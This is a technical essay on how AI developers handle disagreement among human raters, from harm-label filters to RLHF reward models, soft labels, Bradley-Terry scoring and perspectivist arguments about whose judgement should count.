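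The study's prompts raise the same problem. One is about how a school records and shares grades, and another is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts directly, they expected raters to find the second more harmful and, according to their appendix, counted a rater as consistent only if they scored it more than 15 points higher. But in the theme-based measure, the same gap increases the rater's measured inconsistency if both prompts fall under one theme.

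The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers read this as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive, but raters who condemn whole topics could also explain the gap, since they would look both strict and consistent. Without repeat ratings for these prompts, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

The 18.6% figure is uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and compared the majority verdicts. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of these percentages comes close to 18.6%. The researchers also didn't compare these results with those from a random half of the raters, which would probably reverse some close verdicts too.

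There is still evidence that people sometimes contradict themselves about identical answers, but a developer shouldn't dismiss a rater just because their ratings vary within a theme. Repeating some of the items would be a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues put the extra cost at about 5% of the labelling budget, and they leave open whether filtering raters improves the models trained on the data.

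### Consistent and still wrong

Even a perfect repeat test would miss mistakes that raters make consistently. Ana, Ben and Carla misread the policy on fasting plans and would have called the plans harmful again a month later, so the disagreement deconvolution would have counted "harmful" as their primary label. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is consistent but measures something other than what the developer intended.

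A second round like the one Weber-Genzel and colleagues ran is more likely to expose such an error, because Ana would read Dev's explanation. Like a discussion, it works only if at least one rater has noticed the clause about warnings.

A rater can be inconsistent without being careless. Gordon and colleagues note that a fact checker who judges the same article differently on two days may have focused on different parts of it, and might accept either verdict. If Eva changes her mind about the fasting plan because the warning seems adequate to her one day and too weak the next, her two answers together describe the case better than either would alone.

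Carla kept her answer after reading the clause, and her remaining objection is to where the warning appears, so a slip or simple misreading is unlikely. If the policy doesn't specify where a warning must appear, clearer wording might settle the matter. If she still objects after that, she disagrees with the policy, and asking her again won't show whether she or the policy is right.

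## What does a model gain from soft labels?

A developer who can't tell whether Carla's objection is a mistake can train the filter on the votes themselves. The original 3 to 2 vote on the fasting plan gives a training target of 0.6 for "harmful" instead of a plain "harmful". This changes the filter's confidence more often than it changes which answer the filter picks.

### How the loss treats a split vote

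A classifier outputs a probability q that an answer is harmful. Training adjusts the classifier to lower a loss, a number that grows as q moves away from the target t. For a two-way label the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

With the hard label "harmful", t is 1 and the loss is just −log q, which keeps falling as q rises, so training pushes the prediction towards 1. With a soft label of 0.6, the second term penalises overconfidence. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, so 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6.

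| Predicted probability of "harmful" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The developer gets the same result by showing the model five copies of the fasting plan, three labelled harmful and two labelled safe, and averaging the losses. For this loss, training on vote shares is the same as training on every rater's separate label.

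In practice, the training data contains many similar answers, each judged by its own panel, and the panels' majorities sometimes differ. A model trained on majority labels therefore learns how often a panel's majority chooses "harmful", which is closer to 0% or 100% than how often a single rater does. The table shows what the model would learn with plenty of data and raters who vote independently.

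| Share of raters who would choose "harmful" | Learned from majorities of 5 | Learned from majorities of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Adding raters makes each majority label more stable, but it moves the probabilities of a model trained on those labels further from the actual split of opinion. Training on vote shares avoids this problem. If 60% of raters favor an answer, its average vote share is 60% however many raters vote.

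### Why accuracy can hide the difference

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, across all the answers that a calibrated filter scores 0.6, raters choose "harmful" 60% of the time.

Suppose raters split 60 to 40 in favor of calling each of 100 answers harmful. One filter gives every answer a 0.6 probability of being harmful, and another gives every answer 0.99. Both label all 100 answers harmful, which matches the majority each time, so their accuracy is identical. But the second filter's score implies that one rater in 100 would disagree with the harmful label, when 40 would. If the developer sends every answer scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer, the reviewer will see all 100 answers with the first filter and none with the second.

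Accuracy depends only on which side of one half the prediction falls, but cross-entropy measured against the votes distinguishes the two filters, at 0.67 for the first and 1.85 for the second.

### When theory favours separate labels

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out what is lost by discarding the votes in a simplified setting. Each item is a list of numbers, which a set of weights turns into a score. A score of zero marks the boundary between the two answers, and a logistic curve converts the score into the probability that a rater chooses one of them. The weights are the same for every rater.

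The direction of the weight vector sets where the boundary lies, and so determines accuracy. Calibration depends on the vector's length, which sets how fast the probability moves away from one half as items get further from the boundary.

With n items and m raters per item, training on all the labels recovers both. The variance of the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm). Training on majority labels also finds the right direction, but the variance shrinks only as 1/(n√m), and the length comes out too large by a factor that grows with √m. Going from 4 raters to 16 therefore cuts the variance to about a quarter with separate labels and about a half with majority labels, while the majority-trained model becomes roughly twice as overconfident. (These rates hold for typical data and large m.)

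A majority label helps to locate the boundary between classes only if the vote could have gone either way. When the number of raters, m, is large, this is true only of items very close to the boundary, about 1/√m of the total. For the rest, the majority label is nearly certain, and it doesn't show whether 70% or 95% of raters chose it.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that nobody can undo the exaggeration from majority labels alone without knowing how many raters voted and what curve they followed. If a set of items is labelled harmful 68% of the time, the labels could come from panels of five whose raters each vote harmful 60% of the time, or from single raters who do so 68% of the time. In this idealised setting, the model's log-odds are wrong only by a constant factor. A developer who has kept the individual votes for even a modest sample could estimate that factor and divide the log-odds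 by it to restore calibration.

In the formula for separate labels, only the product nm matters, so 5,000 labels should give about the same precision whether five raters judge each of 1,000 items or one rater judges each of 5,000. A developer who wants a calibrated model may therefore not need several raters per item, although with one label each, nobody can see which items raters disagree on.

A model trained on majority votes does nearly as well as one trained on separate labels when raters split close to 50–50 on most items, but it falls further behind when most items are clear. In extreme cases, adding raters makes the majority-trained model less accurate, because the majority labels become so consistent that some boundary separates them perfectly, which makes the fit unstable.

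### When theory favours a combined label

The advantage of separate labels depends on the model having the right curve. Cheng and colleagues show that if raters follow a different curve, or some are more reliable than others, part of the variance no longer shrinks as raters are added. A majority vote still improves with more raters, at its usual slower rate. Both methods still approach the correct boundary as the number of items grows, so the harm from a wrong curve is that extra raters help less. The model trained on majority votes stays overconfident whether or not the curve is right. Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating each rater's curve first and then training on all the labels, which restores the faster rate.

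They tested the theory on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, and report that models trained on majority labels were worse calibrated and less accurate. But the theory assumes that all raters share one boundary and that disagreement is noise around it. If Dev and Eva use a different boundary for diet advice, no single set of weights is right for all five raters, and the theorems don't cover that case.

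Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, start from a different assumption, that each item has one true label and each rater reports it wrongly with a fixed probability. Combining the labels removes errors but leaves only one label per item. Keeping them separate leaves the errors in but provides more data. For a standard loss, separate labels have the lower bound on error when

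d / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / 2N)

Here d is how much combining lowers the labels' error rate, and η is the factor by which the extra labels increase the effective number of items. N is the number of items, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

The bounds therefore favour separate labels when combining them reduces error only slightly, as with few raters or very noisy ones. If raters are wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they are wrong 40% of the time, a majority of three is still wrong 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 15 is wrong 21.3% of the time. The right-hand side also shrinks as N grows, so a larger dataset favours combining. These are comparisons of worst-case bounds, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, so the method with the lower bound may not do better on a given dataset.

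The two papers mean different things by noise, which is why their conclusions about it appear to conflict. Cheng and colleagues find that majority votes lose least on the noisiest problems, while Wei and colleagues recommend against combining labels there. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, raters split because an item is close to the boundary, so the split helps to locate the item. In Wei and colleagues' theory, every item with the same true label has the same chance of a wrong answer, so a 3 to 2 split happens by chance and doesn't show how borderline the item is. Real splits presumably have both causes, which is one reason to look at experiments.

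### What happened on real and simulated labels

An early test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and ship. CIFAR-10H adds about 50 human labels for each of the test photographs. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) further trained existing image classifiers on these photographs, using either the human vote shares or the ordinary hard labels. The researchers switched from accuracy to cross-entropy because cross-entropy reflects how confident a model is when it makes a mistake. The models trained on vote shares had the lowest cross-entropy on two versions of a newer set of photographs, even though they were scored against hard labels, which count only one answer as right.

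Wei and colleagues measured accuracy instead, with mixed results. In one experiment, they simulated raters who were wrong 40% of the time on two small datasets with known answers, one of loan applicants and one of breast tumours.

| Votes per record | Loans: majority label | Loans: separate labels | Tumours: majority label | Tumours: separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.75% | 68.25% | 96.05% | 92.11% |
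| 5 | 62.25% | 65.50% | 96.49% | 94.30% |
| 9 | 62.75% | 65.00% | 95.18% | 95.61% |
| 15 | 68.50% | 64.50% | 95.18% | 96.49% |
| 25 | 71.75% | 64.75% | 96.49% | 96.93% |
| 49 | 70.50% | 69.50% | 96.93% | 96.93% |

The loan results match the theory, since separate labels do better with up to nine votes and majority labels do better with 15 or more. The tumour results show the opposite pattern. The loan results are also weaker support than they seem, because about 70% of the applicants belong to one class and most of the scores are lower than a model would get by always guessing that class.

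With human labels on photographs, the differences were small. On one set with three labels per photograph, about 18% of them wrong, training on separate labels gave 89.77% accuracy and training on majority labels gave 89.52%. Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels did better, but their test, pooled over three loss functions, gave a p-value of 0.708. They treat a p-value above 0.05 as grounds for accepting a difference, but a value this high means that a gap of this size would be common if the methods were equally good.

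On CIFAR-10H, where fewer than one label in ten was wrong, majority labels raised accuracy by about one point with 25 votes (81.79% to 80.78%) and with 49 (81.66% to 80.81%). The difference was statistically significant. It fits the prediction that combining labels helps when raters are accurate and numerous, but the experiment didn't measure calibration, which vote shares had improved in the earlier study of the same labels.

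### A recent test on political tweets

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) provides a harder case for text. It covers the detection of enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or their conclusion unstated. At least three people labelled each of 1,482 tweets about Covid and immigration. Pastor and Oostdijk then trained the same language model to detect enthymemes, once on majority labels and once on soft labels.

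With soft labels, recall on implicit arguments (the share of them that the model found) rose from 0.608 to 0.706 on a held-out test of 149 tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk expected a gain here, since people disagree most about these tweets. But the model found only about five more of the 51 implicit arguments, 36 instead of 31. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, recall on implicit arguments fell from 0.671 to 0.648.

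The overall results are more consistent. The F1 score averaged over the two classes rose from 0.676 to 0.694 in cross-validation and from 0.647 to 0.676 on the test set. Soft labels may therefore have helped a little, though not as reliably as the headline figure suggests.

Even that gain may have another cause. The two models used different loss functions, and the soft-label loss gave extra weight to tweets that were hard for the model to classify. The soft labels also came from the Dawid-Skene method rather than from vote shares. This method can turn a 3 to 2 vote into near certainty, as it did with the fasting plans, so its labels can be almost as hard as majority labels. Pastor and Oostdijk state that their results don't isolate the contribution of disagreement. A cleaner test would use the same loss function for both models and change only the labels.

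### How well can systems predict a split?

In the 2025 LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements) competition, Leonardelli and colleagues scored systems on how well they predicted disagreement among raters. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets. Task A was to predict the soft label for each item, and Task B was to predict each rater's answer.

The organisers replaced cross-entropy with distances that are zero for a perfect prediction. With cross-entropy, even a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split has a loss of 0.67. For unordered labels they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If the raters split 0.6 to 0.4 and a system predicts 0.9 to 0.1, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

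Manhattan distance is too crude for rating scales. If every rater gives a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, predictions of "all 2" and "all 6" both have a distance of 2, though the first is much closer. For scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of votes that would have to move times the number of steps each would move. It is 1 for the first prediction and 5 for the second.

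For Task B, they used the error rate for unordered labels and the average absolute error, as a fraction of the scale's length, for scales. The table's baseline gives every item the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Dataset | Task A: best | Task A: baseline | Task B: best | Task B: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in replies, rated 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
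| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Sentence pairs: follows, contradicts or neutral | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Systems did best on the last two datasets, where the same four people judged every item. On the paired questions, the best system missed a rater's score by 0.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. These datasets had only 50 test items each, and the leading systems could also learn from the raters' written explanations, which most datasets lack.

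Irony was the hardest. For a yes-or-no label, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. In Task B, only the overall winner beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters (506) may be the reason.

The top three systems produced their soft labels by predicting each rater's answer and counting the predicted votes. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second, gave a language model ten of a rater's past answers and asked it how that person would label the next item. They found that their models often predicted unanimity for items that look simple but divide people. In one example, a post recalls the days when the rupee was made of silver, and the reply is "How old are you?"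 More than half of the raters called the reply ironic, though it could also be read as a plain question.

Everyone who rated the test items had also rated training items, so the competition didn't show whether systems can predict the views of new raters. Its baselines also didn't include a model trained on majority labels. The results show that disagreement is partly predictable, but not that soft labels make a better classifier.

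### What a share from five raters can't show

Five raters give only a rough estimate of the share of all raters who would choose "harmful", with the standard error of about 0.22 mentioned earlier. By the usual 95% standard, a 3 to 2 vote for "harmful" is compatible with a share anywhere from 15% to 95%. A unanimous vote can also mislead. If 80% of all raters would call an answer harmful, a panel of five will do so unanimously about a third of the time. The soft label is then 1, the same as the hard label.

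In training, much of this noise averages out over similar items, because vote shares are too high about as much as they are too low. The noise matters more in a test that scores each item separately. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a reply ironic and a system correctly predicts 0.6. The share among five randomly chosen raters would still differ from that by 17 points on average, a Manhattan distance of 0.33. The best score on irony, where replies had about five labels each, was 0.422. Some of that error probably comes from small panels, but the comparison is rough because unanimous items are easier to predict and a system that knows who the raters are can do better than one that predicts the general share.

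The share also depends on which raters were asked. In Pastor and Oostdijk's data, chance-corrected agreement among three raters ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of tweets. They attribute the range mainly to which three people judged each batch. A tweet that divided its raters might have had a soft label of 1 if it had been in another batch.

More raters would make the share more precise, but it would still mix mistakes with real differences. If each rater makes a mistake on 11% of answers, as in the earlier example with repeat ratings, the average target is 0.89 even for items on which everyone holds the same view. A model trained on these targets learns to reproduce the mistakes and is underconfident about easy cases. Correcting the shares for mistakes first, as Gordon and colleagues did for their test scores, would reduce this underconfidence.

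Soft labels wouldn't correct the raters' consistent misreading of the policy on fasting plans. The policy permits these plans, but a filter trained on the raters' votes would give them a 0.6 probability of being "harmful" and be perfectly calibrated to the raters. It would give the same 0.6 to an answer that three out of five raters objected to after careful thought. A reviewer who receives both answers needs the raters' reasons to tell them apart.

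## What happens to disagreement when language models are trained on preferences?

A filter labels one answer at a time, but developers who train a language model usually ask raters which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these comparisons and then train the language model on the reward model's scores. Disagreement between raters can disappear at each step.

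### How votes become scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. To match a share p of votes for A, the gap between the scores has to be log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for a 3 to 2 vote and 1.39 for a 4 to 1 vote. No finite gap matches a 5 to 0 vote, so training keeps widening the gap until a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops it. With majority labels, a 3 to 2 vote gets the same label as a 5 to 0 vote, so training widens the gap in the same way for both.

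Even when the gap between two answers' scores accurately reflects how raters split, the last training step can nearly erase that split. In this step, the developer raises the language model's average score while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the answer's score and a smaller β allows more drift. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and 60% of raters prefer A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds for A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

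### Three answers and two winners

Suppose the user who wants to lose weight before a wedding could get one of three answers. Answer A gives no plan and advises seeing a doctor, B describes a moderate diet, and C describes the five-day fast. Sixty per cent of raters, including Ana, Ben and Carla, rank them A, B, C. The other 40%, including Dev and Eva, want the user to get a plan and rank the answers B, C, A.

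Majority labels on each pair put A first, because A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, pooling the individual votes puts B first, because B wins 70% of its comparisons (40% of those against A and all of those against C) and A wins 60%. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are then 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
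|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores matches all three shares. Every rater prefers B to C, which pushes B's score far above C's, but 40% of raters prefer C to A, which keeps A's score closer to C's.

B may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. But the result depends on more than what raters think of A and B. A would win if answer C were removed, or if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A would also win if the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, because B would then win only 40% of its comparisons.

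### The Borda count and hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins. The result holds if data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to be compared and the reward model can give any answer any score.

The proof uses the fact that, without a penalty on large scores, training ends when each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. In the table, A's predicted 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do its actual 60% and 60%. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the equality between predicted and actual wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

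Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions for that batch or a momentary lapse. In their main example, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families. Most votes go against answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but harms a few badly.

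The comparisons can't reveal this harm because they record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. B could be worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, an average of 1, or worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both cases produce a 50–50 vote, so no method that uses only votes can tell whether B is better than A on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could make the model favor the people with the most extreme views.

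Later work shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. *Differential Voting* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry loss favours the majority's choice on any pair considered alone. The Borda ranking appears only when the same scores have to fit many pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if one evaluator labels each comparison. But one label can't show disagreement between raters, so the "majority" in that case may be a single person's view.

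Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues, who showed that when scores are a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley-Terry training can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. A 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy, also cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff*, shows that reweighting the loss can prevent this.

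LMArena, a website where users vote between answers from two language models, ranks finished systems by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that this method assumes each system has one level of quality, which conflicts with the fact that users want different things.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B becomes

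P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The other version assigns probabilities to ten possible scores. A wide spread is a sign that something hidden affects how people judge the answer.

A developer can then rank answers by the low end of their score distributions instead of the mean. Suppose one answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first ranks higher by mean, but its 1st percentile is −0.3, compared with 0.3 for the second, so the second ranks higher by the low end.

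The researchers tested this on comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models' training data didn't state which criterion applied, but the prompts revealed it, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

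| Reward model and ranking rule | Scored the harmful answer higher | Chose the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious rule, since both new models did worse than the single-score model when they ranked responses by mean score. The disagreement in the test came from two conflicting sets of instructions, partly applied by a language model, rather than from people who disagreed under the same instructions. The researchers compared reward models without training a chatbot on any of them.

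### Why raters disagree about AI answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters disagreed in two datasets whose earlier releases had contained only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four raters compared each pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

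They read samples of the contested pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement in four classes. One pair can have several sources.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
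| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and raters disagreed about which was better.

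Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement and rater errors cause little of it. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the "errors" class covers mistakes in the AI answers, which a rater may overlook or consider minor. No class covers raters who clicked the wrong button, misread the instructions or had no stable preference. The researchers also inferred the sources of disagreement from the answers, without asking the raters for reasons or having them judge the pairs again. Their results show that people could reasonably disagree about most of the contested pairs, but not how many of the votes were carefully considered.

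### Reward models are as confident on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every vote. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher in new pairs.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
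|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about 80% confident on contested pairs, slightly more than on pairs where raters agreed. Training on all votes lowered confidence on both kinds of pair, so it was still similar for the two. On HelpSteer2, the models were a little less confident on contested pairs than on agreed ones.

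A Bradley-Terry model can represent a 3 to 2 vote, so the formula alone doesn't explain the result on MultiPref. The 8-billion-parameter reward models apparently didn't learn to recognise from the text which pairs would divide people. But even with better training, each answer would still get a single score, and a small gap between two scores could mean either that everyone finds the answers about equally good or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences.

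Distributional models were better than Bradley-Terry models at identifying contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model ranked contested pairs as more divisive than agreed ones, using ROC AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-spread method scored 0.549 on MultiPref, but it predicted preferences with only 53.3% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels.

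Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learned from ties and from whether raters preferred an answer slightly or strongly, scored 0.615 and kept the accuracy at 66.4%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of raters' 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648. These scores are better than chance, but a developer who used such a model to remove contested pairs would also remove many that raters agreed on.

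The extra information matters because votes alone can't separate the gap between two answers from the spread. In the formula above, doubling both leaves the predicted vote unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels for individual answers.

Language models that judge answers in tests also tend to pick a winner when human raters disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used chose a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When raters disagreed and one answer complied with a request while the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Such a judge would penalise a developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some raters see a danger. These judges date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

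### Remedies and the information they need

A developer can also train several reward models instead of one distribution, and make their disagreement match the raters'. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains such a set on vote shares. In the diet example, three of five models might rank the answers A, B, C and the other two B, C, A, which would reproduce all three vote shares exactly. The developer doesn't need to know who cast which vote, but has to train several models and decide how to use them when they disagree.

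If the data does identify raters, each rater can have a separate reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a less demanding method in which all raters share a few basic scores and each rater has personal weights for them. For example, one score might reflect caution and another practical usefulness, and Ana might give more weight to caution while Dev gives more to usefulness.

Without knowing who the raters are, the developer would have to infer the groups, and comparisons of two answers may not contain enough information to do so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Suppose each rater compares only one pair of answers, and half of the raters would rank three answers A, B, C while the other half would rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half would rank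 them B, C, A and half A, C, B, although these two groups have different preferences from the first two.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) goes further and trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. If each group's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, the worst-off group gets 0 points from answer A or C and 1 from B, so B wins. Group size makes no difference, so a group of 1% would count as much as one of 40%.

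The method also needs scores that are comparable between groups, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Adding 10 to all of the smaller group's scores leaves its predicted votes unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between its scores. But the larger group would then always count as worst off, and A would win. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale as well as the groups.

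*RE-PO* (2025) takes the opposite approach and gives less weight to raters whose votes seem unreliable. On MultiPref, it raised one language model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 test from 39.3% to 44.4%. Another language model judged that test, so the result shows that the judge rated the trained model's answers more highly, not that the raters who lost weight were wrong. As with the Dawid-Skene method, a rater who consistently holds a minority view can look unreliable.

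| Remedy | Information needed | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| One score, trained on every vote | Individual votes | A near-tie looks the same as two opposed groups |
| Distribution of scores | Several votes per pair, preferably with ties and strength of preference | A cautious rule also penalises answers that are contested only over style |
| Several models matched to vote shares | Several votes per pair | More models to train, and a rule for choosing between them |
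| Separate reward for each rater or group | Who cast each vote, or rankings of three or more answers | Less data for each reward |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Group membership and comparable scores | A very small group can decide the result |
| Less weight for unreliable raters | Who cast each vote | The minority may lose influence for being outnumbered |

### What developers keep and disclose

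Few public datasets contain the information these remedies need. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or a single combined label. They think developers should treat differences between raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), but acknowledge that preserving them takes more money and computation.

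*Whose Gold?* (2026) describes two typical obstacles. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, no two people rate the same item, so nobody can measure disagreement on it. In the data the study used instead, two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. When two raters disagree, the majority label depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule.

Developers also publish little about how they handle split votes. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found reports on major language models had almost stopped describing raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. HelpSteer2 is a partial exception because NVIDIA later published its individual ratings, including those for items omitted from the original release. According to Zhang and colleagues, the omitted items were the ones with the most disagreement, so a reward model trained on the original release would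 have had few of the hardest cases in its training data.

A better training method can't recover votes that a developer has discarded. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) modifies a common procedure that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The modified version uses vote shares to limit how strongly the model learns from contested pairs. If the data contains only a winner for each pair, the modified version is the same as the standard procedure.

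## Whose judgements should count when no label is simply correct?

Suppose a developer has kept every vote on the fasting plan and has established that the remaining split comes from values. The raters agree on the medical facts, and they agree that the policy doesn't specify where a warning must appear. Carla still wants the plan blocked, and Dev wants it allowed. The filter has to do one or the other, so the developer has to choose whose judgement to follow.

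### The perspectivist argument

Perspectivists want the developer to make this choice openly instead of leaving it to a vote count. Their argument has five steps, and a reader can accept the early ones without the later ones:

1. Some questions have more than one defensible answer.
2. Raters answer these questions differently in stable ways, because of what they know, have lived through and care about.
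3. Combining the answers into one label removes some views more than others.
4. People differ in how much they know about an item and in how much a bad decision would cost them, so equal votes can be unfair.
5. Developers should therefore keep the separate judgements and state whose will decide.

Repeat ratings and raters' own explanations are good evidence that some questions have several defensible answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies in which judgements also varied with raters' politics, background and community membership. But not every such difference is about values. In one experiment they describe, people were less likely to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule banned. So some raters may disagree only because they have guessed differently about what a label is for, and would agree if the developer told them.

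To decide how much weight a view should get, perspectivists need the moral claim that equal votes can be unfair, because knowing that the view exists isn't enough. For example, someone who has had an eating disorder may know more than other raters about how fasting advice affects people with that history, and may be harmed more by it.

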